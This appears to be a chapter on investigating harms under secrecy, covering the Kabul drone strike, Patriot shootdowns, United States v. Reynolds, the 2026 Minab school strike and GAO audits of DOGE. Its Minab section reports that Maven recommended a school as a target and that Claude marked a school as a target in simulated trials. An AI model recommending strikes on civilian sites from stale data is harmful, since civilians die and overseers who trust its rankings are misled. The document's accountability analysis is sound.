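Outside evidence was more decisive after a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The military had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because it believed the driver was preparing a bomb attack on the airport. It announced that the strike had stopped an imminent threat, and said a large second explosion showed the car had contained explosives. On 1 September the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, called the strike "righteous".

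The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. On 10 September the *New York Times* published security-camera footage from his office that showed him and his colleagues filling containers with water to take home. Weapons experts who examined pictures of the courtyard found no sign of a second large explosion. A week later the military admitted that it had killed ten civilians, including seven children.

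The camera settled whether the heavy containers a man loaded into a car held water or explosives. The drone's video, shot from above, could not, and analysts who already expected a bomb would see one. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, later blamed execution errors, communication failures and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret new evidence as supporting an existing belief. He also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before launch, but he found no violation of the law of war.

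Said's full report stayed classified. In January 2023 the *Times* obtained, through a lawsuit, 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's separate investigation. Within minutes of the strike, analysts had reported possible civilian casualties, and within three hours they had judged that it killed at least three children. So the military had evidence against its public account almost from the start. As with the draft legal advice on Robodebt, an investigator should ask for the first assessments as well as the final report.

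Task & Purpose's *The military keeps finding it did nothing wrong when it investigates itself* (2021) includes the Kabul strike in a pattern of investigations that spare senior leaders. The evidence also supports the narrower criticism that the official account might have survived if Ahmadi had died in a remote village. Journalists reached his colleagues within days because he lived in a capital city and his office had cameras.

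### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Neither case was caused by a machine wrongly identifying a target. The closest earlier example involved the Patriot, a US air-defence system that shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March it destroyed a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April it shot down a US Navy Hornet, killing the pilot, Nathan White. The Patriot's software used fixed rules about features such as speed and flight path, not machine learning.

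The software classified the descending Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew checked for the automatic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired to protect themselves.

Two official bodies examined the causes. A British board of inquiry published its findings on the Tornado in 2004. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance across the whole campaign and released a short summary in 2005.

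| Possible cause | British board of inquiry | Defense Science Board |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq | Largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and fitted this war poorly |
| Crew | Trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms | Trained to trust the software; they needed more control over it |
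| Procedure and communications | The battery was working alone because its communications equipment had not arrived | Air-defence systems did not share a reliable picture of the sky |
| Identification signal | The Tornado's equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked one set of codes | The signal performed badly across the campaign |

Both bodies put more weight on design, training and organisation than on the individual operators. They differed mainly in the question they asked. The British board asked why this aircraft was lost. Its most useful finding is that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it. The instruction to fire early was therefore a but-for cause of the loss, and the broad rules and the missing signal most likely were too.

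The Defense Science Board considered how such a system would perform over thousands of flights. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be allied aircraft. A crew trained to trust every alarm would be making a serious mistake, even though the software almost always identified aircraft correctly.

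The Defense Science Board's full report stayed classified, and Britain published its findings with some details removed. The exact rules the system used to classify targets as missiles are not public. Outsiders can follow the argument that these rules were too broad, but they cannot test whether a narrower rule would have excluded the Tornado's flight path while still identifying a real missile.

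### *United States v. Reynolds*

When families sue the US government over a secret operation, the government may invoke the *state secrets privilege*, which lets it withhold evidence from a court to protect national security. The leading case arose from an accident in October 1948, when a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the surviving crew's statements.

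The Air Force first argued that disclosure would discourage frank accident investigations. It later added that releasing the report would reveal military secrets. The trial judge ordered the government to let him read the documents in private. When it refused, he treated its negligence as established and awarded damages.

In 1953 the Supreme Court overturned that decision by six votes to three. It held that the head of the department must claim the privilege formally, after personally considering the matter. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but once the judge finds that danger, no need can overcome the privilege. The privilege is therefore stronger than Australia's public interest immunity, which a pressing need can outweigh.

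The justices upheld the claim without reading the report. The government had offered to let the widows question the surviving crew, and the court thought the widows should have tried this first. The widows settled for less than the trial judge had awarded.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found a copy through the internet. The report did not describe any secret equipment in detail. It contained the evidence of negligence that the widows had needed, stating that the bomber was unsafe to fly because the Air Force had not made engine changes, including adding heat shields, that its own technical orders required to reduce the risk of fire.

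The families went back to court and alleged that the government had deceived the judges. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2005. It reasoned that the Air Force might honestly have feared in 1950 that details about a B-29 and its mission would help an enemy, even if they look harmless now. That is a fair defence against an accusation of fraud, but it doesn't show that the whole report had to stay secret. A judge who read it could have separated the information about the missing heat shields from the information about the electronic equipment.

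### Reasons for military secrecy

Some military secrets would help an enemy if they were released. If a government published the rules by which a Patriot recognised an anti-radiation missile, an opponent could try to design a missile that the system would not recognise. Drone footage reveals how much a camera can see and how long it can follow a car. An intelligence report may identify an informant, whom the enemy could kill. The information may also belong to an ally that shared it in confidence.

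The Pentagon's 2023 rules add that reports that are harmless individually may together reveal a pattern. For example, 50 strike reports that each give only a time and place could show which areas drones watch at night. Commands may also limit publication to protect a criminal case or someone's privacy, or to avoid spreading disinformation.

The reasons for secrecy apply more strongly to how the military knows something than to what it did. The military could often say that an officer relied on an old map, or that nobody checked a no-strike list, without describing a sensor. Many of these secrets also lose their value over time, so a decision to withhold information should include a date for reviewing it again.

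### Using evidence that the public cannot see

The simplest remedy is private review by a judge, which might have led to the release of the accident report in *Reynolds*. US courts can do this, and Congress has expressly allowed it in freedom-of-information cases since 1974. However, the judge usually hears only the government's explanation and may not recognise the importance of a software version or an unexplained gap in a log. A neutral technical expert with a security clearance could help.

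Lawyers with security clearances can challenge the government's account more effectively. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay read classified evidence in a secure room, but they may not discuss it with their clients, even when the client is the person who could explain it. A survivor might know that a supposed weapons store was a bakery, but a lawyer who can't describe the photograph can't ask about it. The government also decides who receives a clearance, and courts rarely force it to give private lawyers access to classified evidence in civil cases where it has claimed the state secrets privilege.

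Official investigators with clearances avoid some of these difficulties. An inspector general can compare the strike video, the targeting records and the first casualty report without making any of them public. But the secretary of defense can legally stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing certain sensitive matters, provided Congress is told. Just Security also notes concern about the office's political independence after the Trump administration dismissed one inspector general and appointed a successor with previous ties to the administration.

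An *unclassified summary* gives the public some of the findings while the evidence stays secret. In US criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary only if the defendant could make substantially the same defence with it. If no adequate substitute is possible and the government still refuses disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charge, so the government has a reason to write a good summary. In a civil suit under *Reynolds*, by contrast, the government may win because the evidence is missing.

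Military summaries do not have to meet such a test. After a 2019 air strike in Baghuz, Syria, killed dozens of people, the Pentagon classified its entire later review and published a two-page summary. Inkstick points out that the summary did not reveal whether investigators had spoken to any survivors, which would have been very unlikely to help an enemy.

A useful summary would let readers judge the investigators' reasoning about what caused the deaths. For a strike involving targeting software, it could state whether the software proposed the target or only displayed it, what information the officer saw, how old that information was, and whether the officer had selected the target before seeing the software's output. It should also list the kinds of evidence the investigators sought but did not obtain. An outsider with a security clearance could then confirm that the summary matched the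 classified file, and the military would not have to publish details such as a camera's resolution or a source's name.

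## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in the country's south. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The US military was planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that uses Anthropic's language model, Claude. As of late October, the Pentagon had still not published its findings, so outsiders know far more about the missile than about the software's part in choosing the target.

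### Evidence about the missile and the building

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis written while the Pentagon's inquiry was under way, collects the physical evidence. The research group Bellingcat traced a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile to the Revolutionary Guard naval base beside the school. Munitions experts who examined pictures of fragments for NBC News and CNN found them consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

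The video shows a hit on the base, so it cannot by itself establish what hit the school. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran without offering evidence (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). But by 11 March two US officials had said that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible (The Intercept, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). The closest thing to official confirmation came on 19 May, when Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026).

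Accounts differ on the number of missiles. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives at least one. A UN fact-finding mission counted two, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Just Security counted three. The number matters because the head teacher reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion, which the second missile then hit. Launch records would show whether anyone could have assessed the first hit before the next missile arrived.

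Older satellite images show that the building used to be part of the base. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. A *Washington Post* analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and finds a play area on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had a website and active social media accounts. Anyone who looked could have found the school, but this does not establish whether anyone choosing targets checked.

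Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. Minab's prosecutor gave the lowest figure, which Shalev breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, one short of the total. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave 168, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press story in The New Indian Express. Two American outlets published counts in March. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead, and The Intercept reported at least 175.

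The mission's figure is probably the most reliable, because the mission had months to resolve early confusion. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) describes the monitoring group's own list of victims' names and ages, which others can check for duplicates and omissions.

### From an old database entry to a launch

Nearly everything the public knows about what happened inside the military comes from unnamed officials. The *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and Bloomberg all relied on people with knowledge of the Pentagon's inquiry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate investigations would be.

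The chain seems to begin with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied target data to Central Command. Its entry still described the building as part of the military site, and officers reportedly turned the entry into coordinates without checking it against recent images. The New York Times (2026) suggests that the entry may have gone uncorrected because Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea.

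The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that a US intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but that the note went unseen and the systems involved did not exchange data. If so, the US government had the correct information more than six years before the strike but failed to get it to the people who needed it.

According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Maven then combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. He said it also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target, and proposed munitions and directions of attack. His description is summarised in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven can also suggest and rank targets, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*,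 published by the news site Semafor.

Reports conflict about Claude's role in Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents. The Decoder may have attributed the whole system's output to Claude. None of these accounts describes what Claude did, if anything, with information about the school.

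Albergotti's military sources said that human reviewers would normally check each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and would request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if anything looked odd. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested a comparison for Minab. Bloomberg's sources said that the civilian-harm specialists, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, never assessed the site.

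Anthropic is the model's vendor, Palantir is both Maven's vendor and the integrator that connected Claude to it, and Central Command is the operator. Samaa TV reports that the inquiry was also examining the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which provides satellite images. The record holders in the table are inferred from these roles because no public inventory of the records exists.

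| Link | Status | Record that would settle it | Probable holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building had become a school | Established | Dated satellite images | Public archives |
| The DIA still listed it as military | Reported | The entry's edit history and the date of its last check | DIA |
| An analyst flagged the change in 2019 | Reported | The note and a log of who opened it | The agency that ran the analyst's software |
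| Maven recommended the site | Reported | Maven's ranked list for that day and the data behind it | Central Command, perhaps Palantir |
| Claude processed information about the site | Unknown | Prompts and outputs that mention it | Central Command or NGA, perhaps the companies |
| Reviewers compared old and new images | Unknown | Image requests and review notes | NGA and Central Command |
| Civilian-harm staff did not assess the site | Reported | Requests for review and staff rosters | Central Command |
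| A person approved the strike | Reported, but not who or on what information | The approval record and a copy of what was on the screen | Central Command |

### Whether people or software were to blame

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human error. They said the base would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance, and had probably been on a list Central Command had maintained for decades. They said AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. According to them, intelligence staff missed the changes in the satellite images and failed to add public information about the school to the database.

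Much of this describes how the United States *usually* chooses targets. Albergotti's sources were former military officials and people familiar with "aspects of" the bombing campaign, and the article does not cite Maven's output for that day. Albergotti also argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because even an internet search would have turned up the school. That may be true of an AI system asked to search for schools, but there is no public evidence that anyone gave Maven or Claude that task.

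Bloomberg's account in September relied on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who were better placed to know. As EconoTimes summarises it, military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

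The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, makes a stronger claim than the article, which lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts alongside overreliance on AI. The Pentagon has published no conclusion about AI's role in the strike.

Palantir can argue that the government was responsible for the underlying data, and Anthropic can argue that a human made the final decision. Both could be true. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the decision. As in the insurance and visa cases, it is still unclear whether that person would have chosen the same target without the software.

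Anthropic may not know what role Claude played in the strike. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know. A few days later, *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, a story from the Russian state outlet RT carried by Iran Herald, reported him as saying the use of AI in the strike had not broken Anthropic's rules. Both statements can be true if the rules concern the general kind of use, but then the second is not evidence of what Claude did.

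The UN mission, investigating from the outside, reported on 14 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone explains that the mission rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base had strayed. It concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building and had been reckless about verifying what it was, which it called "beyond mere negligence". This finding does not mean that US forces knew children were inside.

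Sara Hossain, the mission's chair, says in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that its report drew on interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, video and 75 documents from the Iranian government. This evidence was for the whole report, much of which concerns Iran's repression of protesters. The mission could not enter Iran, and Shalev reports that Washington did not answer its three letters. The mission could assess whether the school was recognisable from above, but it had no access to the logs that would show how Maven had presented the building to planners.

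Just Security takes a narrower view of war crimes. It argues that prosecution under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, would require intent and knowledge, and that an error caused by an old database entry falls well short of this. It still considers the failure to verify the target a separate breach of the laws of war. The two sides disagree about the state of mind the law requires, and neither needs to determine the software's role to make its case.

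The factual claims in these accounts can all be true. Suppose that the DIA failed to correct its entry, Maven read the entry and ranked the building as a target, an officer accepted the ranking without opening a recent image, and a commander approved the strike. In that case, people made the original mistake, Maven recommended the school, Palantir did not create the bad data, a human made the final decision, and US forces failed to verify the target.

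Maven's causal role would still be unclear. It *contributed* to the strike if planners would have left the building alone without its recommendation, and *made no difference* if they would have chosen the building anyway. If the military had meant Maven to catch outdated entries, it also *failed to prevent* the strike. None of the accounts suggests that Maven caused the strike by itself.

### What might have happened without Maven

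Planners without Maven would presumably have used the same DIA entry. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map, so this kind of mistake can happen without AI. If a war plan written before Maven was introduced already assigned a first-day missile to the Minab building, that would be strong evidence that the software did not affect the choice of target.

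Maven could have mattered in two ways. Without it, someone who spent hours preparing a list might have opened a recent image and noticed a playground. A slower process might also have produced a shorter list for the first day, and this building might not have been on it. The second possibility depends on how important planners thought the building was, which a ranked list would show.

Lack of time may not fully explain the missing check. If comparing one site with recent images takes half an hour (an invented figure), checking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours, or about 21 people working 12 hours a day for two days. Central Command could presumably have found that many analysts before a war it was starting. Investigators should also find out whether anybody decided that Maven's recommendations did not need the check.

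Central Command could help answer this by telling at least a cleared investigator how many of Maven's recommendations staff rejected, and why. A low rejection rate would be significant if staff had also approved other first-day targets with outdated entries. Investigators could also give the same data, with place names disguised, to planners who had not worked on the strike, and show Maven's ranking to only half of them. If both groups chose the school equally often, Maven's recommendation probably did little to get it selected.

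IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a target in 69 to 72% of simulated trials by the testing company Vals. The result is a reason to worry about using such a model to choose targets. But the trials did not run February's version of Maven on February's data, so they are weak evidence about what happened in Minab and cannot replace a test that does.

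### What a warning about old data might have changed

Maven could have given a warning without advanced AI, by marking any building that nobody had compared with new images for, say, two years. The DIA entry was about ten years out of date, so this rule would have caught it, provided the database recorded when someone had last looked at an image. If staff had merely renewed the date each year, the entry would have seemed current. In that case, connecting Maven to the system that held the analyst's 2019 note might still have produced a warning.

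It is less certain that a warning would have stopped the strike. Reviewers could easily have checked 20 warnings among 1,000 targets, but they might have learned to click past 600 (both warning counts are invented). To choose between these possibilities, an investigator needs the dates on every first-day entry, including the school's.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Like the safety features Uber made available after the Tempe crash, the change suggests a better safeguard was possible. But the change came months after the strike, and the military may have needed new software or data for it.

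Whether Maven failed to prevent the harm also depends on what the military required the system to do. Palantir's contract and the system's specifications would show whether Maven was meant to detect outdated entries. If it was, investigators would want to know why it gave no warning, or who ignored the one it gave. If it was not, the more useful finding would be that the Pentagon adopted a system to speed up target selection without requiring a check on the age of its data. Just Security warns that such software can give an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

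### The delayed report

On 12 March, within two weeks of the strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reports. A few days earlier, 46 Senate Democrats had sent their own letter about the strike, but such letters do not compel an answer.

By then the military had opened a formal investigation. Michigan Public reported that it would take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. As of 19 June, the investigation was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). On 13 July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

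One US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. The first damage assessment is therefore worth requesting separately, as it was after the 2021 strike in Kabul. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had put off an intelligence review connected with the attack. That review could help explain why the DIA never corrected its entry, but the longer it is delayed, the more people may forget about who knew of the 2019 note.

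On 13 October Representative Jason Crow wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking him to reply by 26 October with the investigation's status and a publication date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, the report had been almost finished for months and Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would be withheld until after 3 November at the earliest.

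Bloomberg's sources were again anonymous, and the Pentagon may have had other reasons for the delay. If the election was the reason, as reported, this part of the secrecy was political and was not needed to protect an informant or conceal a camera's resolution. In that case, officials could have released an unclassified summary while they reviewed the rest. The latest confirmed update is from 23 October, when EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had neither published the findings nor announced a release date.

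## Reaching and publishing a finding when evidence is missing

Many investigations have to end while somebody is still withholding records, as the Pentagon was over Minab in October. The investigator then has to decide whether the available evidence supports a finding, and how to publish it without hiding what is missing.

### Comparing the explanations

Take the invented benefits case again, in which a caseworker stopped a family's payment on 3 March after software had flagged the claim. An investigator can work through it in four steps:

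1. List the rival explanations, including those in which the software made no difference.
2. Mark what evidence each explanation predicts.
3. Note which items are missing, who withheld them and on what ground.
4. Ask whether any missing item could reverse the answer.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the investigator has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag prompted the stop | The caseworker opened the flag first, and colleagues paid similar claims without flags | A log showing that the caseworker opened the flag two minutes before the stop | Some records of unflagged claims, which the agency withheld on privacy grounds |
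| A missing document prompted it | A note or letter about the document | A complete file with no such note | Nothing important |
| A manager had told staff to stop all claims of this type | Staff stopped such claims that week with or without a flag | One former employee's vague memory of an instruction | The manager's emails, which the agency withheld as privileged |

The log is weaker evidence than it looks, because a caseworker following a manager's instruction would probably have opened the flag too. The flag is the best explanation for now, but the emails could reverse that conclusion. An investigator with time for one more legal dispute should therefore contest the privilege claim over the emails rather than pursue the vendor's source code, which could not change the conclusion because it would not show how the caseworker reacted.

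Cen and colleagues describe the same difficulty in lawsuits, where several explanations can account for the same outputs but only some of them would make anyone liable. If only the withheld items could distinguish two explanations, investigators should find that either could be true.

### Worst-case bounds

When records of similar cases are missing, the investigator can calculate how much they could change the answer. *Worst-case bounds* are the lowest and highest answers possible with no assumptions about those records.

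In the earlier figures, the agency wrongly stopped 200 of 1,000 flagged claims and 50 of 1,000 comparable unflagged ones, which gave a probability of necessity of 0.75. Suppose the agency withholds some of the 1,000 comparison records. The investigator finds bounds on this probability by counting every withheld record first as a correct decision and then as a wrongful stop.

| | 60 records withheld | 300 records withheld |
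|---|---|---|
| Wrongful stops in the records supplied | 47 of 940 (5%) | 35 of 700 (5%) |
| Lowest comparison rate | 47 / 1,000 = 4.7% | 35 / 1,000 = 3.5% |
| Highest comparison rate | (47 + 60) / 1,000 = 10.7% | (35 + 300) / 1,000 = 33.5% |
| Highest probability of necessity | (0.20 − 0.047) / 0.20 = 0.765 | (0.20 − 0.035) / 0.20 = 0.825 |
| Lowest probability of necessity | (0.20 − 0.107) / 0.20 = 0.465 | 0, because the formula gives a negative number |

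With 300 records missing, the flags could explain most of the wrongful stops or none of them. But the supplied records show the same 5% rate in both columns, so anyone who assumed the withheld records were typical would report 0.75 both times.

That assumption is unsafe because the agency did not choose the records at random. It may have had an innocent reason, such as its lawyers holding the files of people who were appealing, but those files would probably contain more wrongful stops than average. If it chose the records to protect itself, the direction of the bias is hard to guess. It might withhold correct decisions to defend its software, by making unflagged claims look as error-prone as flagged ones, or it might withhold mistakes because it was embarrassed by its caseworkers.

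Investigators can test a finding by calculating how unusual the withheld records would have to be to change it. The flag stops being the more likely explanation when the comparison group contains 100 wrongful stops. With 60 records missing, 53 of them (88%) would have to be wrongful stops, which is hard to believe unless someone withheld them because they were wrongful. With 300 missing, 65 (22%) would be enough.

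The investigator can also try to narrow the range without seeing the files, by asking the agency for a yes or no on each one or by having a neutral reviewer read a random sample. Suppose the reviewer reads 60 of the 300 withheld files and finds three wrongful stops. At the 95% confidence level, at most about 14% of the 300, or 42 files, would record wrongful stops. The highest possible comparison rate then falls to 7.7%, and the lowest possible probability of necessity rises from 0 to about 0.6. The reviewer has to draw the sample, because the agency could pick harmless files.

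These bounds account only for missing records. The true answer could still lie outside them if either of the formula's two original assumptions is wrong.

### Adverse inference

Courts can also respond to missing evidence by drawing an *adverse inference*, a conclusion against a party because it withheld or destroyed evidence. US federal courts treat withholding and destruction differently. If a party disobeys an order to disclose, the judge can treat the disputed facts as established or impose other penalties listed in *FRCP 37 discovery sanctions*, a summary of the federal rule.

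Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs *lost* electronic records. It applies if a party should have kept a record for an actual or expected lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" (quoted by the law firm Skadden, 2018). The judge must find that the party *intended* to deprive the other side of the record before presuming that it was unfavourable, telling the jury to presume so, dismissing the case, or ruling against the party by default.

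*Rule 37(e)* (Joseph, 2015) lists several federal appeals courts that had allowed an adverse inference when a party negligently lost evidence, before the rule changed in December 2015. The change covers electronic records but not physical evidence. In those courts, a company might therefore still face the inference for carelessly losing a damaged sensor, but not for carelessly losing the sensor's log.

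The rule is based on the idea that someone who deliberately destroys a record probably expects it to be damaging. Joseph explains that the other side therefore does not have to prove separately that the loss harmed its case. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article on the new rule, adds that intent alone does not justify the harshest measures.

Allman (2024) calls the required state of mind "specific intent", which is hard to prove when a routine 30-day schedule deletes a log. Even in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where the company had received the missing data, the judge did not find enough evidence of intent.

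An adverse inference can let a court assign liability without establishing what caused the harm. Suppose a vendor deletes a log to hide a badly set threshold, but the harm was caused by an outdated address in the operator's database. A court might presume that the log was damaging to the vendor and hold it liable. An engineer who relied on the ruling to explain the harm would correct the threshold and leave the outdated address in place. The EU rule that presumes a defect when a defendant refuses to disclose evidence has the same limitation.

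Outside court, an investigator can treat a refusal to release records as evidence, but its weight depends on how much more often the holder refuses when the records are damaging. Suppose a vendor would refuse to release 80% of damaging logs and 20% of harmless ones (invented figures). If the investigator initially thought a log was equally likely to be damaging or harmless, a refusal raises the chance that it is damaging from 50% to 80%. If the vendor's policy is to refuse every request, the chance stays at 50%.

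Adverse inferences rarely work against a state, partly because governments often withhold whole classes of documents regardless of their contents, so a refusal reveals little about what a particular document contains. The larger obstacle is that a government making a valid secrecy claim has done nothing legally wrong, so a court has no misconduct to penalise. In *United States v. Reynolds*, the Supreme Court overturned the trial judge's attempt to penalise the Air Force for refusing to produce documents.

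### Combining partial accounts

An investigator can combine the holders' partial accounts of an incident in a grid, with a row for each step and a column for each account.

If two accounts cover the same step and rely on different sources, the investigator can check one against the other. Case numbers and corrected timestamps can show whether an account that begins where another ends describes the same event. An empty row is a gap, and each holder should state in writing whether it has the missing record and, if not, who should have it.

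A series of US audits shows how easily readers can miss a gap. The audits covered people's access to government computer systems and did not involve AI. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025, placed teams in federal agencies. In April 2025 an IT employee of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) told Congress that DOGE staff had unlawfully entered the board's case files in March and might have let foreign actors steal data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the matter by reviewing access forms, approvals and sign-in logs and interviewing staff.

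GAO found no evidence that the DOGE team had used the NLRB systems it had asked to access. But the audit covered only 16 April to 25 July 2025. GAO left out the earlier period to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the NLRB's inspector general. The audit therefore neither supports nor contradicts the allegation about March, although someone who read only its main finding might think GAO had rejected it.

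Another audit found a gap that no office clearly accepted responsibility for. GAO identified 206 people who had worked for DOGE within the Executive Office of the President and asked whether they had received ethics training. GAO reports that the Executive Office did not respond to requests for its training records. Nine other agencies had also employed 64 of these people, and reported that 49 had completed the training. According to GAO, officials said that some of the 28 people on loan from elsewhere should have completed it at their home agencies. Ten agencies supplied information late or not at all.

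By the worst-case method, between 49 and all 206 people had the training. If each office assumed that another had provided it, some people may have had none. A check for outdated data in an AI system could be missed in the same way if the vendor leaves it to the operator and the operator leaves it to the integrator. An investigator can ask all three whether the check was their job and compare the answers with the contracts. If the contracts assign it to nobody, that gap is itself a finding that investigators can reach without secret records.

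### Forms of publication

*Graded confidence* means stating how sure the investigator is of each link in the chain. Sidhu and colleagues describe a simple version, in which analysts classifying AI failures mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential". A more useful grade would also include the reason for any doubt. A cause may be uncertain because the evidence conflicts or because evidence is being withheld, and a disclosure could settle the matter only in the second case.

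In the benefits example, the finding could say that flags accounted for 46.5% to 76.5% of the wrongful stops among flagged claims. It should add that the range is wide because the agency withheld 60 records, and that the estimate assumes the two groups were comparable.

With a *secret annex*, the investigator publishes a summary and gives the full evidence only to people allowed to see it. The summary should mark each omission and give the reason for it, so that readers can tell whether it hides a technical detail, such as a camera specification, or the cause of the harm. An annex can stay closed for a long time, as the sealed chapter of the Robodebt report did, so the investigator should set a date for reviewing it. An annex that accuses named people is also unfair to them if they cannot answer in public.

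A *list of refusals* gives each item requested, its holder, the ground for refusal and how the item might have changed the finding. It should separate records the holder refused to release from those it lost, never made or gave no answer about. Each holder should have a chance to correct its entry before publication.

Even official bodies do not routinely publish such lists. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release, but it depends on companies to provide them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that if a company declines, nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. When the institute has not tested a model, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company refused.

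### GAO's audit of DOGE's data access

In September 2026 GAO published *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected*, whose finding consists largely of what GAO could not establish. The audit covered six agencies and took 18 months. The auditors wanted to know which systems DOGE teams could use and whether the agencies had enforced their security rules. Four agencies reported that the teams had access to more than 23 systems in total. GAO could not determine whether team members could, for example, view personal information or alter data.

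| Agency | What it supplied | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Access levels for eight systems; proof that six team members had a privacy briefing and four finished security training | Proof that the others finished the training |
| Department of Education | Security rules signed by five of six members | The sixth member's form; details of access levels |
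| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Evidence of background checks on two members | Whether one of them, from 2017, had a favourable result |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial information on access | Anything on security controls |
| Small Business Administration; Department of Veterans Affairs | Nothing on access or controls | Everything GAO requested on both |

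GAO's public summary lists most of these omissions by agency, so readers can see that one missing form is a much smaller gap than an agency not responding at all.

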